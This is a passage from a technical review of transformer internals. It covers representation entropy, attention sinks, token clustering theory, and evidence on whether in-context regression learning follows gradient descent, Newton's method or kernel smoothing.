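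In the earlier example of four tokens at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, making the first token 100 times longer lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.003 bits, even though the other three haven't moved. But the coding rate, the other measure of compression, rises from 4.09 to 10.19 bits with the same accepted error as before. Rescaling every token to length 1, which is roughly what normalisation does before attention, restores the original arrangement and entropy. A dip in entropy is therefore weak evidence for the kind of compression that CRATE's derivation describes.

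To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output for the marker token alone in LLaMA3-8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the marker grows in several stages, and the dip disappeared only when they removed the MLP output at all of them. This shows that the MLP, not attention, produces the long vector in these models. The theorem linking one long token to low entropy holds for any set of vectors. The theorists proposed it to explain a dip that others had already found, but the interventions then confirmed a new prediction.

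This also explains a puzzling result from Skean and colleagues, who measured entropy after each operation inside a layer. The outputs of attention and the MLP were usually only mildly compressed, but entropy dropped sharply after the model added them to the existing representations. Once an early MLP has lengthened the marker's vector, the residual connection carries that long vector into later sums, even if later attention and MLP outputs don't contain it.

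*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the long vector's extreme values, called massive activations, emerge within one layer. This is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that compresses a little at each step. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that, near the end of the network, the ordinary tokens grow longer while the marker stops growing or shrinks. Their lengths become similar again in roughly the last 15% of the layers, and the entropy recovers. Gemma-7B reaches the same imbalance between the marker and the ordinary tokens by shrinking the ordinary tokens first.

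Most attention heads in the compressed layers also attend heavily to the marker, making it an "attention sink". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that normalisation turns the marker's huge vector into a nearly constant input with few large entries, which makes sinks possible. The marker's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens. Attention therefore moves relatively little information in the layers where entropy is lowest, whereas in the compression account attention does the compressing. Removing the MLP output in LLaMA3-8B also eliminated the sinks, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that sinks persisted in some models even without the entropy dip.

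### Does lower entropy go with better performance?

Skean and colleagues found that middle layers gave better representations than the last layer on nearly all of 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts, and linked this to compression. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the link. It finds the same dip in entropy, but representations that cleanly separate texts by meaning rather than by shared words appear only in later layers, after entropy has started to rise.

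Next-token prediction, the task the models were trained for, improves later still and is best after the compression has reversed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the final output matrix to intermediate layers to see what each layer would predict. On WikiText-2, perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models it fell most sharply as the entropy recovered.

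There is less evidence about whether energy falls across layers. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) measures an energy based on repulsion between tokens, using prompts made up of different words on the same topic. This energy falls and then rises across the layers of a pretrained transformer, which counts against the idea that the network steadily lowers it. Each layer could still lower a different energy, because the one measured here doesn't depend on the layers' weights.

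### Theorems about clustering

The energy account also suggests that attention should draw tokens together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, proved this for a simplified transformer. They treat depth as time, so that tokens move continuously instead of jumping from layer to layer:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, V x_j.$$

The matrices stay the same over time, and $V$ combines the value and output matrices. Nothing limits the tokens' lengths, so the theorems describe their positions after dividing out the overall growth. As time goes to infinity, the tokens gather at shapes that depend on $V$. If $V$ is the identity, they approach the boundary of a convex shape with flat faces. If $V$ has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, they gather on at most three parallel hyperplanes (flat surfaces with one dimension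 fewer than the space). Both results also need conditions on the query-key product. In one dimension, nearly every token eventually attends to one of a few "leaders".

With normalisation, repeated attention steps bring the two tokens in the earlier example together. The angle between them starts at 90 degrees and falls to 72 after one step, 52 after two and 32 after three.

The theorems leave out multiple heads, MLPs, normalisation and the causal mask, and they require the same weights in every layer. Some later theory adds some of these parts back. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) studies a causal model with normalisation, in which tokens can settle into two clusters on opposite sides of a circle. Its simulation with grouped-query attention supports the mathematics, but it used two-dimensional tokens and 5,000 identical blocks, whereas language models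 have far fewer layers and their weights differ from layer to layer.

ALBERT is a better test because it is a trained language model that uses the same weights in every layer. Its symmetry scores are also among the highest that Saponati and colleagues measured. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, a follow-up paper, Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT-xlarge and compared the directions of all pairs of tokens. The pairs became more closely aligned up to the last of its 24 layers, and running the shared layer for up to 48 steps strengthened the effect. The theory predicted this, although the test used only one paragraph and a model unusually close to the theorem's assumptions.

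Ordinary decoders behave differently. *OrthoRank* (2025) measures the angles between tokens in five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Through successive layers, tokens throughout the text turned towards the sink token, but not consistently towards an ordinary token at position 50. If the tokens were merging into a single cluster, they should also have turned towards that token.

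The sink somewhat resembles one of the theorem's leaders, since many tokens attend to it, but it forms by a different mechanism. In the theorem, attention itself pulls tokens towards the leaders, whereas in the decoders that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, an MLP creates the long vector behind the sink, and heads that attend to it output almost nothing. Researchers also noticed and explained sinks in language models separately from the theorem.

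## How can attention run gradient descent on examples in the prompt?

In the compression and energy accounts, an attention layer improves the token representations themselves. In the gradient-descent account, the layer trains a small implicit model on the examples in the prompt. This model isn't stored in the network's weights, but the token representations carry its predictions and errors. Changing these in the right way has the same effect as storing and adjusting the small model's weights.

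Most of the theory concerns linear regression, because it allows exact formulas. A prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its output $y_i$, followed by a query input $x_q$ whose output the network must predict. A hidden linear rule connects inputs to outputs and changes from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorise it during training.

### The construction for linear attention

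Von Oswald and colleagues put each example into a single token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and give the query the token $(x_q, 0)$. The implicit model predicts $Wx$, and its loss on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2.$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ from the starting weights $W_0$ changes them by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

If $W_0 = 0$, the model's prediction for the query after the step is

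$$\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

This is linear attention, with $x_q$ as the query, the inputs $x_i$ as keys and the outputs $y_i$ as values.

Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2. The gradient is $\tfrac12(-2\cdot 1 - 4\cdot 2) = -5$, so the weight moves to 1, and the model predicts 3 for a query input of 3. Attention can make the same prediction without computing the weight. It multiplies each example's output by the dot product of that example's input with the query, adds the results, and scales the sum by the step size divided by the number of examples, which gives $\tfrac{0.2}{2}(2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6) = 3$.

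The matrices that do this are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I.$$

The query and key matrices keep the input and discard the output. The value matrix computes the implicit model's error, $W_0x_i - y_i$. The layer leaves every $x_j$ unchanged and subtracts $\Delta W x_j$ from the entry that holds $y_j$. In the example, the two tokens become $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, so their second entries hold each output minus the prediction from a weight of 1. The query token's second entry goes from 0 to $-3$, and the final read-out flips the sign to give 3.

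A second layer of the same kind fits what is left over. It raises the implicit weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6. (The construction leaves the query token out of the keys and values, since otherwise the second layer would treat it as another example.)

This head doesn't meet the symmetry condition of the energy account. The change in a token's output entry depends on its input entry, but the input entry never changes, so the update's Jacobian is asymmetric. Although the layer takes a gradient step on the implicit model's loss, its update to the token is not a gradient step on any energy of that token.

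In real prompts, an input and its output occupy separate tokens, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on prompts that alternate between inputs and outputs. After about ten times as much training, its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the next token. This suggests that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax attention, which is better at copying.

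### Do small trained models find this solution?

To compare a trained layer with the construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input coordinates. They then used 10,000 regression problems to choose the best step size for a single gradient step, and compared the two methods on 10,000 validation problems.

They measured how far the trained layer's predictions were from those of a gradient step, and how each prediction responded to small changes in the query input. For a linear model, that sensitivity is the model's weight vector, so the second measurement compares the two implicit models directly. The trained layer matched the gradient step's loss of about 0.2, and the two sets of weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

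Two different algorithms could still produce similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the trained layer's matrices with the constructed layer's. Multiplying $W_K^\top W_Q$ by a number and dividing $W_OW_V$ by the same number doesn't change the output. After correcting for this, the trained products looked like the constructed ones. Averaging the two layers' weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions, because averaging the weights of two networks that work differently usually produces a network that performs badly.

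The match depended on how many different problems the layer was trained on. With a fixed set of 128 problems, the trained layer did not align with gradient descent, but with more than about 2,000 it aligned almost perfectly.

The fit is also worse with the components that ordinary transformers use. A single softmax head could not match a gradient step. When the scores are small, each softmax weight is roughly proportional to one plus the score, and the "one" adds an unwanted average of all the values. Subtracting one head's output from another's can cancel this average, and von Oswald and colleagues found this cancellation in the weights of a trained two-head layer. That layer's predictions came much closer to gradient descent, but its loss was still higher. Normalising the tokens also made the fit worse.

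### One step is the best a linear layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) later explained why training finds this solution. It studied the same kind of layer on noisy regression problems, with inputs and hidden weights drawn from standard Gaussian distributions. It proved that any setting of the layer's matrices that minimises the training loss makes the layer output the same prediction as one step of gradient descent starting from zero weights.

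The best prediction for these problems comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its solution is $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ lists the outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A linear attention layer can't compute the inverse matrix, so it has to approximate the solution with simpler products of the examples. Mahankali and colleagues show that, because the Gaussian distributions favour no direction, the layer's closest approximation is a multiple of $X^\top y$, which is what one gradient step starting from zero weights produces.

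The best available solution can still be poor. As the noise goes to zero, the formula for the step size implies that one gradient descent step on ten examples with ten coordinates each recovers, on average, only 48% of each true weight, while least squares would recover all of it.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which is a gradient step rescaled differently in different directions. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) independently proved similar results in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Mahankali and colleagues credit Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) with proving that training with very small steps reaches the best solution.

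Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rule with nonlinear ones, such as the outputs of a random neural network. The best layer still takes a gradient step on a *linear* regression problem, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the rule doesn't change how likely the rule is. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the outputs. This makes the one-layer result less informative about larger networks. A layer that can compute little else will appear to run gradient descent whatever rule it has to learn, but a deeper network with softmax attention and MLPs can compute many other things.

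### What deeper models compute

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, worked with complete transformers, including softmax attention and MLPs. They showed that a single layer can perform any of four basic operations: moving numbers between tokens, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a fixed linear map. A chain of nine such operations takes a gradient step on one example. It computes the prediction, subtracts the true output, multiplies the error by the input, updates the weights and applies them to the query. A second construction updates a ridge regression solution one example at a time, which requires wider token vectors because it must store a matrix.

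Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs only one layer per gradient step and uses every example at once. They point out that nobody has shown that training finds weights like those in Akyürek and colleagues' construction. Akyürek and colleagues tested trained models by comparing their predictions with those of textbook algorithms. On noiseless problems with eight input coordinates, their best model, with 16 layers, agreed closely with least squares and much less well with a single gradient step or a nearest-neighbour method.

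With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one. With noisy outputs, the model followed ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that amount of noise. When the noise variance was a quarter of the variance of the hidden weights, the model's mean squared difference from this ridge solution was about 46 times smaller than its difference from least squares.

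The best match also changed with depth. One-layer models were closest to a gradient step, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover chosen quantities from a model's token representations. On problems with four coordinates, the probes could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This order fits an algorithm that computes $X^\top y$ on the way to the weights, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because both gradient descent and ridge regression use $X^\top y$. Nonlinear probes also worked better than linear ones, whereas both constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read.

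### Gradient descent or something faster?

Many algorithms eventually reach the least-squares solution, so we can't tell from a deep model's final predictions which one it uses. Researchers have instead looked at how quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer.

Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because the step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several linear attention layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant they call GD++ fitted much better. At each step, it also transforms the inputs by

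$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are now the inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If the total squared size of the inputs is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, with $\gamma = 0.1$, the transformation changes these to 1.44 and 0.81. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, which allows later steps to make faster progress in both directions.

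A linear attention layer can transform the inputs and update the outputs at the same time, as GD++ does. With a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, GD++ matched a trained five-layer model almost perfectly. However, when each layer had its own weights, averaging a deeper model's trained weights with the constructed ones usually raised the loss. The evidence that these models run GD++ therefore comes mainly from their predictions.

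Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers are closer to iterative Newton's method. This is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. It approximates the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ by repeating

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM,$$

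and then multiplies the result by $\sum_i x_iy_i$ to get the weights. With a single coordinate and $S = 4$, starting from $M = 0.1$, the successive values are 0.16, 0.218 and 0.246, approaching the correct 0.25. The relative error is 60% at first, then 36%, 13% and 1.7%, so each error is the square of the one before.

Gradient descent on the summed loss with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step, leaving 60%, 36%, 22% and 13% of the original error after the first four steps. In general, $k$ Newton iterations from this kind of start give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps.

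Fu and colleagues compared the predictions of successive transformer layers with those of successive iterations of Newton's method. Each middle layer matched about three Newton iterations, which would multiply the equivalent number of gradient descent steps by eight. The models also learned from data in which the inputs varied very unevenly, a condition that makes gradient descent converge slowly. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) extends the comparison to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two classes, using trained transformers with up to 40 layers.

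This rules out one plain gradient step per layer as a description of these models. The evidence that they use Newton's method is weaker. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run $k$ iterations of the method in about $k$ layers, but their trained models improve about three times as fast per layer as that construction, so the models aren't following it layer by layer. Any algorithm with a similar rate of improvement would fit the same measurements.

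The two sides are also closer than their names suggest, because GD++ uses information about curvature too. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its transformation resembles the start of a series for the inverse of $XX^\top$. Ahn and colleagues found that a generalised version of GD++ is a critical point of the training loss for deep linear attention. The gradient is zero at a critical point, but that point isn't necessarily the best solution.

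### Models trained to predict sequences

The models described so far were trained on regression prompts, so learning from examples was their whole task. Language models learn to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a task closer to this. They trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence, where each vector was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so to predict well a model had to estimate it from the earlier vectors, using each vector and its successor as an example.

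A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly, including a useful starting guess for the hidden matrix. The causal mask makes deeper models harder to describe, because an early token can use only the few vectors before it. Its errors therefore don't reflect later examples, and stacking the one-step construction gives a biased, slower algorithm. In the 2023 paper's alternative construction, most layers gradually rescale the current vector, as a preconditioner would, and a final layer takes one gradient step. With enough layers, the result approaches ridge regression.

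The weights of trained six-layer linear models were so orderly that von Oswald and colleagues could replace each head's 3,200 parameters with 16 and keep almost the same performance. They found it hard to interpret the simplified formula as their construction, so they relied on probes instead. The probes recovered both the next vector and the rescaled current vector more easily in deeper layers, as the construction predicts.

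Standard transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and normalisation gave similar probing results. Their first layer combined neighbouring tokens. When the vectors had enough coordinates, replacing any one later softmax layer with linear attention barely changed the loss. As sequences got longer, the error of three-layer and seven-layer models fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the construction to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is more impressive. This evidence still comes from error curves and probes, whereas for a single linear layer they could match the weights.

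In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences in which the hidden matrix multiplies each coordinate by its own complex number of absolute value 1. They proved that training converges to one gradient step on a least-squares problem if the layer's starting weights have a particular diagonal form and certain averages of products of the first vector's coordinates are zero. These averages are zero if the coordinates are independent with a mean of zero and the relevant moments are finite.

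Even then, the layer may predict badly. If the first vector is Gaussian, the ratio of the prediction to the true next value tends to 1/5 on average, even for long prompts. Each coordinate keeps the same absolute value throughout a sequence, and a coordinate of size $r$ needs a step size of $1/r^2$ for a correct prediction, but the layer uses one step size for all coordinates and sequences. Large coordinates dominate the squared error during training, so the learned step is too small for typical ones. If the first vector has just one non-zero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size suffices and the predictions become correct.

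Zheng and colleagues also studied sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates the condition on the data. They proved that training doesn't lead to a plain gradient step here, and their simulations suggest that it leads to a preconditioned one.

### What "mesa-optimiser" means here

The term "mesa-optimiser" comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on the risks of learned optimisation. "Mesa" is the opposite of "meta", and the term distinguishes an optimiser inside a trained network from the base optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights during training.

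The word "optimiser" can suggest more than the experiments found. In the regression models, the inner optimiser adjusts an implicit matrix to reduce the squared error on the vectors in the prompt. The number of layers limits how many steps it can take, and its results last only as long as the prompt. It doesn't choose between actions or predict their consequences, and it has no preference about anything outside the prompt.

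A system that pursues a goal in the world would have to represent possible outcomes, rank them, and select actions that make the preferred ones more likely. Fitting a regression could be one component of such a system, but it doesn't imply that the system has a goal, since a spreadsheet can also fit a trend line. Von Oswald and colleagues call their result a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimisation and say that more work is needed outside controlled settings.

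### Softmax attention and classification

Language models choose among discrete tokens, which is closer to classification than to regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the account to classification with softmax attention. Each prompt contained 100 labelled points on a sphere and one more point for the model to classify. Each of the five classes had a hidden vector, and a point belonged to the class whose vector was nearest.

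The linear attention construction barely changes for classification. One gradient step from zero weights on a linear classifier gives class scores proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$, where $y_i$ is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

For softmax attention, the implicit model is a kernel classifier. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of some longer vectors computed from them, so a linear model of those longer vectors can draw curved boundaries between classes. The relevant kernel here is

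$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 = 2 - 2x\cdot x'$, so the kernel is a constant times $\exp(x\cdot x'/\sigma^2)$. This is the exponential in the softmax formula. The softmax also divides by the sum of these terms over all the examples, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a step size that adapts to the prompt. It is smaller when many examples lie near the query.

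Trained one-layer softmax models closely matched this algorithm once its two free parameters, the kernel width and the overall step size, were tuned. The models and the algorithm had almost the same loss and gave almost the same probability for the correct class on individual prompts. But some trained models used a different strategy, attending to the examples *farthest* from the query and ruling out their labels.

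Further experiments tested which feature made softmax attention better than linear attention. Kernel gradient descent with a tuned kernel width but a fixed step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, though its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident. Keeping the adaptive step size but fixing the width at a poor value helped much less.

Calling this gradient descent is less natural than it was for linear regression. Usually we fit a model to the examples once and then apply it to any query. Here the step size depends on the query, so each query gets a differently fitted model. The same formula can be described more simply as a weighted average of the examples' labels, with more weight on examples closer to the query. Statisticians have used such averages, called kernel smoothing, since the 1960s.

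The same ambiguity affects every one-step result that starts from zero. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a single step is equivalent to kernel smoothing, and argue that the two differ only when several layers correct one another's errors. For a one-layer model, both descriptions give the same answer to every prompt, so no choice of test inputs can distinguish them.

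## Do small trained models keep to the algorithm when the data change?

Most rival algorithms agree on some prompts but not on others. Suppose a model was trained only on prompts in which the average squared input is 1. Given the examples $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, least squares divides the sum of the products $x_iy_i$ by the sum of the squared inputs and gets a weight of $4/2 = 2$. A cruder rule that averages the products also gets 2. Testing the model on more prompts like these can't show which rule it uses. If we double the inputs and keep the same hidden weight, the examples become $(2,4)$ and $(-2,-4)$. Least squares still gives 2, but the cruder rule gives 8.

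Doubling the inputs is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Shifts make good tests because an algorithm's steps determine its output for any input, while training constrains a network's output only on data like the training data. But if a shift would also make the proposed algorithm fail, a model that fails in the same way is evidence for the proposal.

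### What one linear layer learns

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out exactly what training does to one layer of linear attention. Their training prompts contain $N$ noiseless examples of a linear rule, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix is $\Lambda$. They prove that training with infinitely small steps reaches the lowest possible loss, provided the starting weights have a particular form and are small enough. Given a prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer then predicts

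$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_i y_i x_i\right), \qquad \Gamma = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input coordinates' variances. This is one preconditioned gradient step from zero weights. Least squares would use the covariance of the examples in the prompt, but $\Gamma$ comes from the training data and stays the same for every prompt.

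Short training prompts therefore limit the layer permanently. With ten coordinates of variance 1 and ten examples per training prompt, $\Gamma$ is $2.1\,I$, so the predictions stay at the 48% average mentioned earlier even if a test prompt contains a million examples.

The formula also shows which changes in the data the layer can handle. With long enough prompts, it can handle noisy labels and unusually large hidden weights, and if the true rule is nonlinear, it comes close to the best linear approximation. It can also handle an unusual query, as long as the examples resemble the training data. But multiplying all the inputs by $c$ makes the prediction $c^2$ times too large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer doesn't implement least squares, which is unaffected by such scaling. However, a plain gradient step with a fixed step size makes the same error, so this failure supports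 the gradient-descent account of a single linear layer.

Training on more varied inputs doesn't solve the problem for this layer, because it still has only one fixed matrix. When each prompt's input variances were drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best layer's predictions averaged a third of the true values, even with unlimited examples.

Zhang and colleagues also trained full transformers with the GPT-2 design, which did better. Those trained with fixed variances could handle varied ones of about the same average size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs helped, although the models were less accurate than least squares at nine times the variance. Their errors jumped when a prompt contained more examples than any in training. The researchers suspect that the position vectors cause this, since training never adjusts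 the vectors for positions it doesn't reach.

### A wider range of coefficients

Scaling the labels is a broader test than scaling the inputs. Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, Newton's method, kernel smoothing and gradient descent from zero weights all multiply the labels by quantities that depend only on the inputs, so tripling every label triples the prediction and multiplies the squared error by nine. A model whose predictions don't scale this way isn't running any of these algorithms, at least not on the larger labels.

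Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers with 12 layers and eight heads to predict the values of polynomials, with a separate model for each degree from 1 to 6. Every prompt had a new polynomial, and inputs and coefficients came from the range $-1$ to 1. The labels contained no noise, so two examples determine a straight line and seven determine a polynomial of degree 6. At test time, the researchers kept the input range the same and widened the coefficient range.

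The table shows the mean squared error for straight lines, with two kernel methods for comparison. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on the longer vectors that a kernel represents.

| Largest coefficient | Transformer | Kernel smoothing | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.023 | 0.000022 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.000094 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.00021 |
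| 5 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 2.75 | 0.0023 |

Least squares stays exact throughout. The errors of both kernel methods grow roughly a hundredfold when the coefficients grow tenfold, as the scaling rule requires. Under the same rule, the transformer's error in the last row would be 0.0009, but the measured error was about 30,000 times larger. The models for higher degrees behaved similarly, with errors between 29 and 38 at ten times the training range.

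Naim and colleagues call this a cliff, which fairly describes the loss of precision, but the error grows more gradually relative to the size of the labels. At twice the training range, it is only 2% of the error of a model that always answers zero. It reaches 15% at three times the range and 65% at ten times.

Another test used lines from the training range but multiplied every label in the prompt by the same factor. The model's predictions grew more slowly than the labels, so it broke the scaling rule even in this simple case.

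### Two proposed causes

The first cause Naim and colleagues propose is the normalisation just before the model's final read-out. It limits the length of the vector the read-out receives, so the model's answers must fall between two fixed limits. A sloped line eventually passes these limits, and the model must be wrong beyond them. Normalisation inside the layers doesn't have this effect on its own, because the residual connection can carry large values past it.

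Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, had already seen predictions level off at what they called boundary values, often near the largest and smallest values in the training data. Adding layers didn't remove the problem. With coefficients ten times as spread out as in training, the error was 153 for a model with one layer and one head, 74 for one with 12 layers and 65 for one with 18, compared with 199 for always predicting zero.

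The final normalisation does limit the model's output, but this limit can't be the main reason for the errors at ten times the training range. If it were, a model trained without the final normalisation should have a lower error there. Such a model was as accurate as the standard model on familiar data, but its error at ten times the training range was 36, compared with 27 for the standard model. Removing the normalisation from an already trained model raised the error to 434 even on familiar data, but that test is unfair because the read-out was trained on normalised vectors.

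The second proposed cause is that attention narrows to a few tokens. If the highest of $n$ scores exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, the softmax gives that token a weight of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If one of 41 tokens scores at least 5 above every other, it gets at least about 0.79 of the attention weight. Naim and colleagues measure how widely a head spreads its attention by $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, which equals $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and 1 when one token gets all the weight. In the first layer of the straight-line model, the average of this measure fell to about 1.8 when the query input could be nine times as large as in training. A head that effectively uses fewer than two tokens can't combine information from many examples.

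This evidence has a gap, because the attention measurements came from prompts with unusually large query inputs, while the errors in the table came from unusually large coefficients. Flattening a trained model's attention weights didn't fix the problem, and neither did training new models with flatter softmax attention. Models with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights, also failed outside the training range. Two-layer attention-only models failed there too, which means the MLPs aren't the cause. Concentrated attention may contribute to the failure, but the experiments don't show that it is necessary.

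### Inputs from unfamiliar directions

Accuracy can also fall when the test inputs are no larger in magnitude than the training inputs. Naim and colleagues trained a straight-line model on inputs between 0 and 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply on inputs between $-1$ and 0.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, made a similar change in more dimensions. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on linear regression with 20 input coordinates, but drew every input from the same ten-dimensional subspace. The models did well on new prompts from that subspace and badly on prompts from the ten dimensions perpendicular to it. Least squares was equally accurate in both subspaces because it treats all directions alike. Restricting the hidden weights instead of the inputs gave similar results.

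This rules out least squares and plain gradient descent as general descriptions of these models, but not a learned preconditioned step. In a single linear layer, the part of the matrix that handles directions missing from the training data has no effect on the training loss, so training leaves it at its starting values. Such a layer would also fail in those directions, even though it still takes a preconditioned gradient step.

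Hill and colleagues also found a simple way to detect unfamiliar prompts. For each prompt, they collected the final representations of its input tokens and found the mutually perpendicular directions along which these were largest. Across familiar prompts, the top two directions were almost identical. They call this a spectral signature. They used some familiar prompts to define a region that should contain 95% of such prompts. Among new prompts, about 94% of familiar ones fell inside the region, compared with 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a model trained on all 20 dimensions, both figures were above 90%.

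Prompts with a stronger signature also had lower errors. However, this correlation was calculated across familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. A weak signature could still be a warning that a model is about to fail, and using it this way doesn't require knowing what algorithm the model runs.

### Errors that stop shrinking

If each layer carries out a step or two of an iterative algorithm, deeper models should keep getting closer to the answer until they reach the limits of computer arithmetic. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, found that transformers' mean squared error instead levelled off near $10^{-5}$, about a billion times worse than gradient descent's, even when the examples fully determined the answer.

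Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, extended this to models of up to 64 layers, on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. At first, error fell faster with depth than it does with steps of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found. The improvement then faded, and 64 layers did little better than 32. The best models reached an error of about $10^{-8}$, almost a million times larger than that of gradient descent.

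Multiplication seems to be part of the problem, since gradient descent needs many products. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers between tokens and to apply a fixed linear map with errors of about $10^{-8}$, but an eight-layer model trained only to multiply pairs of numbers only got its error down to $10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues prove that one softmax attention head can't square its inputs exactly.

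A plateau alone is weak evidence against an algorithm, since a network could follow the right steps with slightly inaccurate multiplications. The shift test in the same study is harder to explain this way. When Liu and colleagues made the hidden weights ten times larger, a 12-layer transformer's error grew by a factor of $10^8$. If the transformer had followed the scaling rule, its error would have grown by a factor of 100.

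The researchers also trained three-layer networks to carry out a single gradient step, then applied them repeatedly. These networks used linear attention or another design built only from additions and multiplications. They reached errors of about $10^{-13}$ and handled larger hidden weights much better. But when the researchers trained such designs in the standard way, on solved problems, the error fell only to about $10^{-5}$.

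### Training data and the choice of strategy

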